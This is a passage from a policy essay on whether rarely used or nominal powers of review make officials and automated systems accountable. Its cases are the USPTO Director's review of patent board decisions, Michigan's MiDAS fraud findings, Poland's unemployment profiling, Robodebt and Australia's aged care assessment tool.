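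### When subordinates anticipate the superior

Defenders of a rarely used power of reversal can reasonably argue that a low override rate can be a sign of effective control. When a superior reverses a few decisions, her subordinates learn what she wants. To avoid being reversed, they begin to decide as she would, so she has less to correct. If what she wants is the right answer, review has lowered *e* before any case reaches her.

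Patent judges have given some evidence of this. In early 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 234 of them, and 204 replied. Wright (2022) reports in *Patent Trial and Appeal Board*, her testimony to Congress, that 75 per cent of those who replied said oversight by directors and managers had affected their independence, though only 24 per cent called the effect large. Of the 142 who reported working on challenges to issued patents, 95 had felt pressure to change part of a decision because managers reviewed drafts. In interviews, some judges said they felt pressure even in cases where no director or manager had a direct role, as we would expect from the anticipation argument.

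The survey supports the argument only in part. The judges were mainly describing guidance and comments on drafts, whereas Director Review was only about seven months old and applied after a decision. Besides reversal, they had to fear a lower performance rating if they refused mandatory comments. Some said managers rarely influenced decisions on whether a patent was valid, and according to GAO's final report, *Patent Trial and Appeal Board* (2022), some said managers stayed out of most cases.

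By June 2024, after GAO recommended clearer rules, the patent office had issued rules that keep the Director and managers out of judges' decisions until they are issued and make any feedback on drafts optional. The changes make the judges more independent but also remove one way for them to learn what the Director wants in a particular case. A small number of Director Reviews is therefore weaker evidence that judges are anticipating what the Director wants than it would have been under the old rules.

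Subordinates who anticipate a superior's reaction are also following the superior's wishes, which may differ from what the law gives the claimant. If the housing department head wants to save money and the examiners know it, they may refuse doubtful claims that they ought to allow. The head will have no reason to reverse these refusals, so the override rate will be close to zero while *e* is high. The argument can help show that the head controls the decisions, but it does little to show that the decisions are right.

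Neglect can produce the same low rate, but it should leave a different pattern over time. If examiners are following the head's wishes, their decisions should shift after a reversal or when a new head arrives with different priorities, whereas they should stay the same if nobody is paying attention. The head probably also has to reverse a decision now and then, because examiners who never see a reversal will stop expecting one.

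### Anticipation and software

A program that applies a fixed income test will refuse the same claim however often the head reverses its decisions. The anticipation argument can therefore hold for software only if someone uses the reversals to correct it. That person has to record why the head reversed a refusal, find out whether the same fault affects other claims, change the program and test the change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the term "tracking" for a system whose behaviour responds to human reasons. If a department could show that each kind of reversal became rare after it corrected the program, a low override rate would be some evidence that the program now does what the head wants.

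Automatic retraining can lower the override rate while leaving most mistakes in place. Clerks in the southern office approve 1,900 of the 2,000 wrong decisions they review. A program that learns from the clerks would treat those 1,900 as correct, and might learn to avoid only the 100 mistakes they caught. The override rate would then fall to zero, and 1,900 decisions would still be wrong.

The people around the software can still anticipate what a superior wants. An engineer who expects a superior to reverse harsh refusals may set a more generous threshold, so the power to reverse can influence thousands of decisions without anyone using it. But a clerk who expects trouble from his manager for slowing down the queue may stop overriding the program altogether. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore includes among its conditions for oversight that overriding should not harm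 a reviewer's career where an office measures throughput.

### What the rate proves alone

An override rate of 1 per cent means that reviewers changed one output in a hundred. They therefore corrected mistakes in at most 1 per cent of cases, since some of the changes may not have corrected a mistake. The rate alone does not show whether there were few mistakes to correct or whether reviewers missed any.

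The limit becomes useful once somebody has measured *e*, because *d* cannot exceed the override rate divided by *e*. If a blind sample showed that 17 per cent of the program's proposals were wrong, clerks who overrode 1 per cent of them could be catching at most about 6 per cent of the mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* holds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing it. That is too strong when the operator has handled few cases. If 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, a clerk who has handled 50 claims has about a 60 per cent chance of having met no mistakes. After 1,000 claims without an override, it would be very hard to believe he was checking them effectively.

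An override rate cannot show whether anyone is held accountable for the result. Establishing that would require knowing whether the head of the department has ever had to explain a mistake that review missed, and what the department did about it.

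## Patent decisions and the Director's rarely used review

The best-documented example of a rarely used power of review is the Director's power to review patent judges' decisions at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). These judges are humans who hear arguments and write reasoned decisions, so the example concerns nominal control by a superior and applies to automated decisions only by analogy. The analogy also favours nominal review, because a company that loses a patent has lawyers, a written explanation and an appeal to a court, none of which the housing claimant can count on. If a rarely used power of reversal leaves little accountability at the patent office, it will probably leave less in a benefits office.

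### From petition to final decision

A patent ends with numbered *claims*, which define what its owner can stop others from making or selling. Someone who wants the patent office to cancel claims, often a company that the owner is suing, files a petition for inter partes review. The petition may argue only that the invention was not new or was obvious. The owner can respond, and the office then decides whether to hold a trial, a step called *institution*. The statute forbids a trial unless the Director finds a "reasonable likelihood" that the challenger would win on at least one claim. Even if a petition meets this test, the Director may refuse it for reasons unrelated to its strength. Lawyers call this a *discretionary denial*.

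If the office institutes a review, three patent judges conduct the trial and issue a final written decision. The loser has 30 days to request Director Review, and may also appeal to the Federal Circuit. (A related procedure, post-grant review, has a slightly higher threshold for institution.)

The Director has power over two decisions. The first is whether to institute a review, which Congress assigned to the Director and directors for years delegated to the judges. The second is the final decision, which the judges make but the Director has been able to replace since *Arthrex*.

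### Review by a stand-in

The office set up an interim process for Director Review on 29 June 2021, eight days after the Supreme Court's ruling. *USPTO Director Review Is A Rare Remedy After Arthrex* (Darby and Griswold, 2022) describes the process. A party could request review free of charge in up to 15 pages, and the Director could reconsider any question of fact or law without deferring to the judges. A committee advised on which requests deserved review. The office did not name its members, but its guidance suggested that they included patent judges, so colleagues of the judges who had decided a case might advise on whether it should be reviewed.

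At that time the office had neither a Director nor a deputy. Andrei Iancu had resigned as Director in January 2021, and Kathi Vidal did not take over until April 2022, according to Law360's *Hirshfeld's Arthrex Clearance Empowers Interim Leaders* (2022). Under a standing order from 2016, the Director's duties passed to the Commissioner for Patents, Drew Hirshfeld, whom the Secretary of Commerce could appoint without Senate confirmation. In October 2021 Hirshfeld refused Arthrex's request in a one-page order, without giving reasons, and declared the judges' ruling "the final decision of the agency".

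Arthrex went to the Supreme Court because no Senate-confirmed official could review the ruling against it. It won, but no such official then considered its case, so the company complained to the Federal Circuit that it had never received the remedy the Supreme Court ordered.

The Federal Circuit rejected the complaint in May 2022. Chief Judge Moore (2022), in *Arthrex, Inc. v. Smith & Nephew, Inc*, relied on an 1898 case in which the American consul general in Siam had fallen ill and left a missionary, Lewis Eaton, in charge. The Supreme Court held in that case that an inferior officer could do a superior's job for a limited time under special conditions. Eaton had served for 309 days. Hirshfeld refused Arthrex's request on his 268th day, and the President could have replaced him with an acting Director at any time.

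Arthrex also relied on the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, which restricts who may fill in for a Senate-confirmed official. Moore held that the Act covers only duties that the official alone may perform, and that the Director may delegate decisions on requests for review. The government's lawyer told the court that the Director could delegate every duty. Moore found it "disquieting" that the government thought the Act had no effect on the patent office, but held that its wording was clear.

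She described the Constitution's requirement in very modest terms, as a Director with "the option to review, if she so chooses, a final Board decision". After this ruling, the Director need not use the power, the post can be temporarily vacant, and a sitting Director may delegate the power to someone else. In 2023 the Patent Office created a Delegated Rehearing Panel, to which the Director can send a review.

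Some accountability survived, because the President could be blamed for leaving the post empty and Hirshfeld, who signed the order, could have acted. But he gave no reasons for anyone to question. The only detailed answer Arthrex received came from the Federal Circuit, which examined the judges' findings on the patent and upheld them. Court review protected the company, but it was not the supervision within the executive branch that *Arthrex* required.

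At least 73 of the first 132 requests for review included an objection to Hirshfeld's authority, according to Wong and Menon's *What does USPTO director review really change?* The law firm Finnegan wrote that a confirmed Director might solve some of the "legitimacy problems" but that doubts about Hirshfeld's decisions might linger.

### How often the Director steps in

Wong and Menon found that by 30 November 2021 Hirshfeld had denied 75 of the 132 requests, granted one and granted another in part. One party had withdrawn its request, and 54 requests were still pending. He had thus granted, at least in part, 2 of the 77 requests he had decided, or 2.6 per cent. The same article also gives a higher figure of one grant in ten, but only for cases that the office had paused until the Supreme Court ruled.

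Darby and Griswold counted three grants of review and nearly 150 denials by the end of March 2022. In all three grants, the legal error was plain, and Hirshfeld sent the case back to the judges instead of deciding it himself. In two of them, the Federal Circuit had already found much the same error in a related case, so he was applying the court's corrections.

The longest count is Crowell & Moring's *Update on Director Review Grants of PTAB Decisions 2.5 Years After Arthrex* (2024), by a law firm that used the office's own list of requests. (PTAB stands for Patent Trial and Appeal Board.)

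| Period from June 2021 | Granted on request | Share of requests granted | Begun by the Director unprompted | Count by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 30 November 2021 | 2, one of them in part | 2.6% of those decided | Not counted | Wong and Menon |
| To March 2022 | 3 | About 2% of those decided | Not counted | Darby and Griswold |
| To 15 February 2024 | 12 | 5.3% of decisions with a request | 21 | Crowell & Moring |

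For the last row, Crowell & Moring counted a group of related cases as one review but calculated the percentage from individual decisions, so dividing 12 by 5.3 per cent does not give the number of requests. Citeline's *Patent Office Issues Proposed Rule For Rarely Successful Director Review Requests* apparently put that number at 328 in April 2024. If so, the Director had granted review of roughly 17 decisions, which fits 12 reviews if some covered several cases.

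The 33 reviews amount to about one a month. Over the same period, the office instituted about 750 trials a year, according to USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2026), so the Director left nearly all decisions unreviewed.

The 33 also include both final decisions and decisions on whether to institute a trial. At first a party could request review only of a final decision, and the Federal Circuit upheld the office's refusal to accept requests about institution. The office began accepting those requests in July 2023. Vidal had already taken up several institution decisions on her own initiative in 2022 and early 2023, and used them to tell judges when they should refuse a trial, for example when a challenger files one petition after another against the same patent. Every Director Review decision that Crowell & Moring list as binding on later panels began this way.

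Crowell & Moring's count stops in February 2024. The office updates its list every month, so anyone can extend the count, but the resulting rates will be misleading unless each kind of review is compared with the number of decisions of that kind. The office closed 875 petitions between October 2025 and March 2026, according to USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics FY 26 Q2 Outcome Roundup* (2026). Of these, 244 ended in a final written decision and 458 ended when the office refused a trial. Five reviews of final decisions, for example, would be about 2 per cent of final decisions but 0.6 per cent of all closed petitions.

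Neither percentage would measure how many of the judges' mistakes were overridden. Hirshfeld's denials may have followed careful reading by the committee, or very little, and an order without reasons doesn't show which. Four of the twelve who commented on the office's proposed rule also wanted a fixed standard for the Director's review. The office declined to set one in USPTO's *Rules Governing Director Review of Patent Trial and Appeal Board Decisions* (2024) because *Arthrex* did not prescribe how the Director should review. An outsider who reads a denial therefore can't tell whether the Director agreed with the judges, or thought them wrong but the case unimportant.

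### The Director takes over institution

Use of the Director's other power, over institution, changed abruptly in 2025. In March, Coke Morgan Stewart, then Acting Director, took decisions on discretionary denial away from the judges. She also added grounds for denial, including the parties' "settled expectations" where a patent had long been in force. The share of petitions that led to a trial fell from 68 per cent in the first quarter to 23 per cent in the third, according to RPX's *PTAB Institution Rates Dropped in 2025 Amid Discretionary Denial Expansion* (2026).

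John Squires became Director later that year and at first delegated his new control over these decisions back to Stewart, who was by then his deputy. She and a judge who stood in when she had a conflict of interest had decided 526 cases by 9 October 2025 and denied 61 per cent of them, as Cook, Sloan and Johnson (2025) report.

From 20 October, Squires made the whole decision on each petition himself, including whether it was strong enough. He told the judges in *Director Institution of AIA Trial Proceedings* (Squires, 2025) that he would consult at least three of them on each petition and issue routine decisions as "summary notices" without an explanation. By the end of the year, he had instituted 27 of the 196 petitions decided this way, or 14 per cent.

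From October 2025 to June 2026, according to the office's figures, the Director denied 407 of 681 petitions (60 per cent) on discretionary grounds at the first stage. Squires took over 19 days into that period. At the later stage, which includes petitions that had entered under the earlier arrangements, the office granted a trial in 314 of 416 cases (75 per cent). Altogether, 38 per cent of petitions led to a trial, compared with 68 per cent two years earlier. Most of the refusals therefore reflected policy about when to hear a challenge rather than a view that the challenge was weak.

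Squires added to that policy in March 2026, when he announced that he would also consider whether the parties make their products in the United States and whether the petitioner is a small business, as Crowell & Moring's *New USPTO Memorandum Adds Domestic Manufacturing and Small Business Factors* (2026) explains.

### Whether heavy use makes decisions more legitimate

Squires defended the takeover in an open letter that the USPTO (2025) published with his instructions. His legal argument is strong. The statute says that the Director shall determine whether to institute a review, so he was taking back a job that Congress had given to his office. He also argued that judges who decide whether to hold trials, and then conduct them, may appear to be "filling its own docket", though he accepted that the suspicion might be unfounded. And when Stewart let petitions through to the judges, they had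 at one point instituted more than 95 per cent of them. He took this as a sign that judges might be reading her referral as a signal. (It might equally mean that she had already removed the weak petitions, although her grounds for denial were mostly about other things.)

His main argument was accountability, since a Senate-confirmed official would make the decision openly and answer for it. On the theory behind *Arthrex*, this is better than an unused power because it is clear whose policy it is. Stewart's original memorandum also gave a practical reason, which was that the change would free judges to deal with appeals from applicants whose patent claims examiners had rejected. The wait for those appeals fell from 28 months in May 2025 to just over nine months in April 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026).

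Critics can reply that one named decision-maker is of limited use if he doesn't explain himself. In November 2025 Squires had to amend a notice to show which petitions he had denied on discretionary grounds and which because they were weak, as WilmerHale's *PTAB/USPTO Update* (2025) records. Until then, a company could have lost without learning which of two quite different reasons applied to it. The courts offer little help, because judicial review of decisions on institution is generally not available. People have tried anyway. Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* (2026) counts 17 lawsuits in 2026 that name Squires as a defendant. (Unified Patents itself challenges patents, so it has a stake in the dispute.)

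It's also unclear how much of the deciding Squires did himself. The 196 petitions came to about nineteen a week, each with technical arguments about earlier inventions, and he had an agency to run. In January 2026, *Squires Institutes 8 Patent Reviews, Rebuffs 47 Petitions* (Schliep, 2026) reported on 55 outcomes together. Squires may have studied careful summaries from the three judges he consulted, which would be enough under the Australian approach in *Carrascalao*, or he may have just signed what they recommended. It would help to know how often he departed from their advice, but the office's trial statistics don't include that figure. A superior who formally decides every case can be as nominal a reviewer as one who never reopens any. The high denial rate doesn't rule this out, since the judges could have been applying his policy for him.

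Even if Squires weighed every petition himself, a discretionary denial leaves the patent's validity unexamined. The 407 denials therefore did not make the office's decisions about patents more accurate, though they did make its policy easier to attribute to a responsible official.

The change also affected people who never received a denial. Challengers filed 106 petitions between July and September 2026, down 70 per cent from a year before, according to Unified Patents. Many turned to *ex parte* reexamination, in which an examiner reconsiders the patent. Reexamination requests outnumbered petitions by almost two to one. The Director's discretionary denials fell from 245 to 29 over the same year because there were far fewer petitions left for him to deny, not because he had become less willing to deny them.

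Political accountability did work to some extent. *Squires Confirms PTAB Judges Will Resume Institution Calls* (Kass, 2026) reports that Squires had to answer questions in the Senate on 29 September 2026, where he confirmed that judges would soon resume deciding whether petitions were strong enough. Senators would have found it much harder to question a Director about the results if he had merely left the judges alone.

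### Handing part of the decision back

Squires made the change in a memorandum of 10 November 2026, which took effect six days later. *Squires Returns Merits-Based Institution to PTAB Judges* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the change had been in preparation for several months. The Director still decides first whether to deny a petition on discretionary grounds. Three judges then assess the remaining petitions, and if they institute a review, three different judges conduct the trial. Separating the two panels addresses the complaint that judges fill their own docket, and the Director does not have to decide everything himself.

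The judges must also briefly explain the points they found important. Wolf Greenfield's *USPTO Director Returns Merits Review Of IPR And PGR Petitions* (2026) calls this a material change from the past year's summary notices. Companies may therefore get better explanations from the judges, who are subordinates, than they got from the Director, who is the accountable official.

But Squires attached instructions. The statute requires a reasonable likelihood of success on at least one claim, whereas judges must now refuse a trial unless the petition makes the required showing for a "substantial majority" of the claims it challenges. If the evidence on a claim is evenly balanced, the judges must treat the challenger as having failed on that claim. National Law Review's *USPTO Returns Merits-Based Institution Decisions to PTAB* (2026) argues that these instructions matter more than the return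 of the decisions to the judges, because the judges will apply the approach Squires developed while he decided alone.

Critics can object that the Director has raised a threshold that Congress set. He can answer that Congress set a minimum and left him free to refuse more petitions. The instructions are public, they apply to every petition, and critics can compare them with the statute. None of this was possible with a summary notice. The instructions are also the closest thing in this history to control over software. An official who can't read every file can still decide what subordinates must look for and which side loses when the evidence is balanced. A program would follow such an instruction exactly, even when the result was absurd, while a patent judge might notice the absurdity and say so in the decision.

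### Software in search and examination

Far more people deal with the office's examiners than with its judges. An examiner searches for earlier documents, compares them with the claims in an application and decides whether to allow a patent. Since 2022 examiners have had an AI tool that looks for documents similar to an application. In October 2025 the office also began a pilot in which software searches before the examiner starts work and sends the applicant a ranked list of up to ten documents. In both cases an examiner decides what the documents prove and signs the result. A junior examiner also needs a more senior colleague's signature.

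The patent itself carries a signature from the top of the office, but the signature is plainly nominal. In the *Arthrex* appeal, Smith & Nephew pointed out that officials filling in for the Director had signed more than 668,000 patents in the previous decade, and Arthrex did not dispute the figure. Moore cited it as a reason to reject Arthrex's reading of the Vacancies Act, which would have cast doubt on all of those patents. Nobody could have read so many, but that does little harm provided an examiner considered each application. If examiners came to rely on the software without checking it, the signature would not make up for the missing check.

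The office's trial statistics do not cover examination, so they contain no override rate for the search tools. Such a rate would be of limited use because it would not count the relevant documents that the software failed to find. An examiner can dismiss an irrelevant document in a minute, but a missing one can lead the office to grant a patent it should have refused. The office could use a blind audit of a sample of applications to measure how often the software misses relevant documents.

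Trial results are no substitute for this measurement. Between October 2025 and March 2026, judges found every claim at issue unpatentable in 149 of their 244 final decisions, but challengers choose the patents they think are weakest, and the examiners may have searched years before the new tools arrived. Time pressure is a more immediate reason to measure, because an examiner who is short of time has an obvious incentive to stop searching once the software has supplied a list. Kass reports that the question of whether the office had sacrificed patent quality to get through its backlog also came up at the Senate hearing in September 2026.

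## Benefits decisions and the officials who sign them

Officials in Michigan re-examined tens of thousands of individual decisions, some made by software alone and others with an investigator's involvement. The patent office has no comparable evidence. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013, and until August 2015 the program could find people guilty of benefit fraud without staff involvement.

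### How Michigan found fraud

Judge David Lawson of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises* in December 2020. MiDAS, which he called "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", applied *logic trees*, chains of fixed rules written by the agency. It had no way of assessing intent, which fraud requires. When an employer's wage records did not match what a claimant had reported, the program sent her a questionnaire. If she did not reply within ten days online, or fourteen by post, the logic trees led to a finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she also indicated that she had not given false information on purpose.

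The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant did not pay, it took her tax refunds and then part of her wages. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming in June 2013. In May 2014, the program posted a questionnaire to her online account. She says she did not see the questionnaire. In 2015 the agency charged her $7,095 for overpaid benefits and a penalty of $28,380.

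Some of the mismatches came from the agency's own arithmetic. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency often spread the total evenly over the weeks. It recorded Khadija Cole as earning exactly $733.45 in each of thirteen weeks in 2014. Under this method, someone who earned a quarter's wages in April, lost her job and then claimed benefits would seem to have been working all along. It is much the same mistake as counting one back payment as monthly income. (Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency while she was bankrupt, so her case shows how the method worked but not that it gave the wrong answer about her.)

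Staff could carry out any step except generating the questionnaire. For each step, the file showed either an employee's name or the word "batch", meaning the program had acted. An employee opened Kristen Mendyk's three cases, but the program took each one from pending to closed within seconds, between eight in the evening and one in the morning. A witness for the agency nevertheless testified that an examiner had made the decisions.

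In Michelle Davison's file, staff names appear beside every entry but one in the relevant period. The agency still found that she had committed fraud, because she had not answered a questionnaire sent to an address where she says she no longer lived. She won on appeal in 2017. Staff applied the same logic trees as the MiDAS program, so an examiner who followed the rules also had to treat silence as fraud. Lawson wrote that agency employees and MiDAS had both "automatically determined" that the plaintiffs had committed fraud.

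A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had advised the agency to have examiners review decisions recommended by the program. But under CSG's proposal, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only to disagree with the program. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too harsh on claimants, though that reluctance may have been the agency's best safeguard.

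### Two error rates

After a settlement in an earlier lawsuit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. It published the final results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| | Decided by the program alone | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
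| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Number reversed | About 34,200 | About 9,900 |

(People often quote a figure of 93 per cent for the automated findings. It comes from a first, partial review, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covered.)

The figures are consistent with human involvement having halved the error rate, but they don't establish it, because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random. If the cases it referred had stronger evidence of fraud to begin with, fewer of those findings would have been overturned on review whatever the investigators did. If it referred the hardest cases, the investigators may have done better than the comparison suggests.

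It is also unclear how closely the investigators examined these cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), described them as having "some level of staff involvement", which could mean anything from calling an employer to typing in old forms. For instance, an employee typed in Hyon Pak's handwritten answers from 2012, and about four hours later "batch" closed his cases with findings of fraud.

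The review covered only cases in which the agency had imposed a fraud penalty, so it left out claimants whom investigators had cleared. Nobody can therefore calculate a detection rate from these figures. An investigator who cleared nine innocent people and wrongly penalised a tenth would have caught 90 per cent of the mistakes, but only the tenth case would be in the review.

A reversal also did not always mean the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they should not have had but had not intended to commit fraud. The interim report gives reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with staff involvement. In 72 per cent of them, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless employers supplied weekly figures, which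 they were often unwilling to do. Some of these claimants may have broken the rules, but the agency could no longer prove it. In another 15 per cent, reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new.

So the difference between 85 and 44 per cent is weak evidence of what the investigators added. The 44 per cent matters more, because it shows that the agency still issued nearly 10,000 fraud findings with a person involved that it later withdrew. The reasons for the withdrawals suggest why review failed to prevent them. Reviewers who accept averaged wages as proof will repeat the program's mistake however carefully they read the file. They would have needed weekly pay records, and permission to reject the agency's method, to catch it.

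Appeals exposed few of these mistakes at the time. They resolved 4,955 cases from the period, about 7 per cent of the total. Many other claimants did not learn of the finding until the deadline to appeal had passed, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

### Who answered in Michigan

The words "authorized by" appeared on the fraud notices above the name of Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became the agency's director in April 2014. In a second *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises* ruling in 2021, Lawson, of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, wrote that she had the final say over forms and program changes and received updates every week or two. By the reasoning in *Arthrex*, that role would make her responsible for every notice, but she testified that she knew of no "issues" beyond the occasional hiccup.

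But she did use her power in August 2015, when she ordered the agency to switch off automatic fraud findings after staff told her the program was finding fraud too often. The next month, a Labor Department official told her that a fraud determination "may not be made by an automated system". She replied that the agency's staff had found no such limit in the regulations. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, said he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded", though it is unclear whether he gave it to her or her predecessor.

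Lawson allowed the claims against Moffett-Massey and Geskey to go ahead. In 2023 a federal appeals court reversed him in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, holding that both officials were immune because existing law had not clearly established that these notices and appeal rights were inadequate. By then the case involved only four people. The agency had accused each of them after their benefits ended and had collected the money months or years later. The court did not decide whether the notices violated the Constitution. Claims against two contractors were still pending.

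The state itself did have to pay. The agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910 and took his tax refund in June 2015, even though he had protested in time. That September it declared its own findings "null and void" and returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven Michigan Supreme Court justices held that people can sue the state for damages if it violates their rights under the Michigan constitution, unless they have another adequate remedy. They found an ordinary benefits appeal inadequate because the plaintiffs' complaint was that the agency had used MiDAS to take property without a fair process. In deciding this, the justices assumed that the allegations were true. The three dissenters would not have allowed damages, and two of them argued that only the legislature could create such a claim.

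The parties announced a $20 million settlement three months later. A judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the settlement covered about 3,000 people, so the average payment was at most about $6,700. The agency's review had covered 49,910 people, and by August 2017 the agency was already refunding more than $20.8 million.

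Claimants got some money back, but more than ten years after the program went live, no court had ruled on whether the director had violated their rights. When the settlement was approved, her successor, Julia Dale, said that the lawsuit had pointed out "the limitations of our existing computer system". Her statement put some of the blame on the technology for rules that the agency had written, which is the reverse of a moral crumple zone.

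Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identified. The ban addresses what happened to Mendyk, whose cases "batch" closed at night. It might not have helped Davison, because a named employee could apply the same rule about unanswered questionnaires.

### Poland's profiles of the unemployed

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program to decide what kinds of help an unemployed person could apply for. A clerk interviewed the person at a computer, and the program scored each piece of information from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. The total put the person in one of three profiles. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, puts the shares at 2 per cent in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III.

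The interview was less open than it looked. A person asked about her main obstacle to finding work might explain that she cared for a sick parent and that the last bus left at five, but the clerk then had to choose one of 22 set answers.

Clerks at Polish job centres reportedly changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. Neither that rate nor the reasons for it are confirmed, so it is weak evidence, and it doesn't show that clerks were satisfied with the program. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites a government evaluation in which 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. If the reported rate is right, many clerks were probably leaving profiles unchanged without believing in them.

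The override rate could also understate the clerks' influence. A clerk who knew how the answers affected the score could choose answers that led to a better profile, and the program would record no override. Whether clerks did this often is unknown, but any system in which the same person enters the information and reviews the result has this problem.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argue in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling the unemployed blurred the criteria for getting help, excluded large numbers of people from it and deprived them of a right of appeal. Many complained through administrative law anyway.

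Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights brought the successful challenge to the law, objecting that it allowed the use of personal data without proper guarantees (*The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal*). The challenge had little to do with the clerks. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified in the statute which data the program could use, instead of leaving this to the government. The government then decided to abandon profiling.

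The system lacked lawful authority, and more diligent clerks could not have fixed that. The tribunal's ruling required elected representatives to decide on the system's design, which is close to what Green asks for. According to the reported figures, the clerks' power to change individual profiles had done little to correct a system that most job centres wanted to change.

### Robodebt and the missing officers

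Australia's Robodebt scheme also relied on averages. It compared what welfare recipients had reported with their tax records and spread their income evenly over the year. If a woman earned A$26,000 in the first six months, then lost her job and received benefits for the next six, averaging would give her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those in which she earned nothing, so she would appear to owe money.

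Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to the findings reproduced in Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Their job included checking discrepancies and contacting the people concerned. The Royal Commission found that the first online version of the scheme had "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), which quotes the passage, calls the change "automating the human out".

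The commission criticised the software for having "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", and said that a trustworthy system must have "human agency at its centre" (both quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). It recommended explaining the process to people in plain language and publishing the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them.

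A sign-off on each debt would not have been enough to fix this. An officer who approved averaged figures all day would have sent out the same debts, as Michigan's investigators often did. The old officers were useful because they could ask for payslips and could handle only so many cases. Without them, the government could send out unlawful debts much faster.

The scheme also had a legal flaw, and *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, in the Law Society of New South Wales journal *LSJ*, traces who knew about it. The Department of Human Services set out the scheme in June 2014 without identifying the law as an obstacle. In November, the separate Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time. In January 2015, Human Services gave its minister, Marise Payne,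 a brief that mentioned a possible need to change the law.

Ministers had full power to stop the scheme but depended on officials to tell them why they should. The commission's preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how far public servants went to "oblige ministers on a quest for savings". It also reports "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Defenders of a rarely used power of reversal would expect subordinates to anticipate what their superiors want. These officials did, and doing so led them to depart from what the law required.

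In its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a later Australian government placed "ultimate responsibility" on its predecessor's ministers, a finding that governments accept more easily about their opponents. It also accepted that there had been serious failings in the public service and in the institutions that should have stopped the scheme. It accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. An April opinion article in The New Daily (2026) complained that Australia still had neither the consistent legal framework for automation nor the monitoring body that the commission had recommended.

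### Aged care assessors who cannot disagree

Since November 2025, older Australians who want publicly funded care at home have been assessed with the Integrated Assessment Tool. An assessor visits or telephones, asks about health, mobility and circumstances, and enters the answers. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels. The assessor cannot change the level, even if she is sure it is wrong.

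Under official guidance of May 2025, assessors would have been able to accept or adjust the result, HelloCare (2025) reports. But a Senate inquiry heard that the government had decided in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove this power, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. If so, the guidance came about a year after that decision.

The law still gives the decision to a person. Officials at the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing explained in notes released under freedom of information law that "assessment delegates" decide each classification under section 78 of the Aged Care Act (*Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool*, 2026). But the delegates must follow the criteria and methods in the rules, and the algorithm carries out those methods. The department says the tool is rule-based, not artificial intelligence.

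Although a named official decides every case on paper, as supporters of real human decisions want, the official has nothing left to decide once the answers are in. One could defend this by saying that the rule-makers have already decided, as with a fixed income limit. Everyone with the same answers then gets the same level, and nobody's funding depends on how generous their assessor is. But on that defence, the official's approval is a formality, and the rule-makers are answerable for people whose needs the questions do not capture.

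The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, took a different line when an independent MP asked him in February 2026 whether this was "robo aged care". He said that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" but relies on it (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). This accurately describes where the algorithm gets its information, but it does not answer the complaint that experienced clinicians could not overrule the result.

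Critics say the tool has rated some people as needing less help than they were already receiving. The department has responded with two changes that leave the prohibition in place. It has added a way to escalate disputed cases, although Liao, writing for an aged care guide, says the assessor still cannot change the classification. It also now lets assessors reopen and amend an assessment, which The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes as a workaround.

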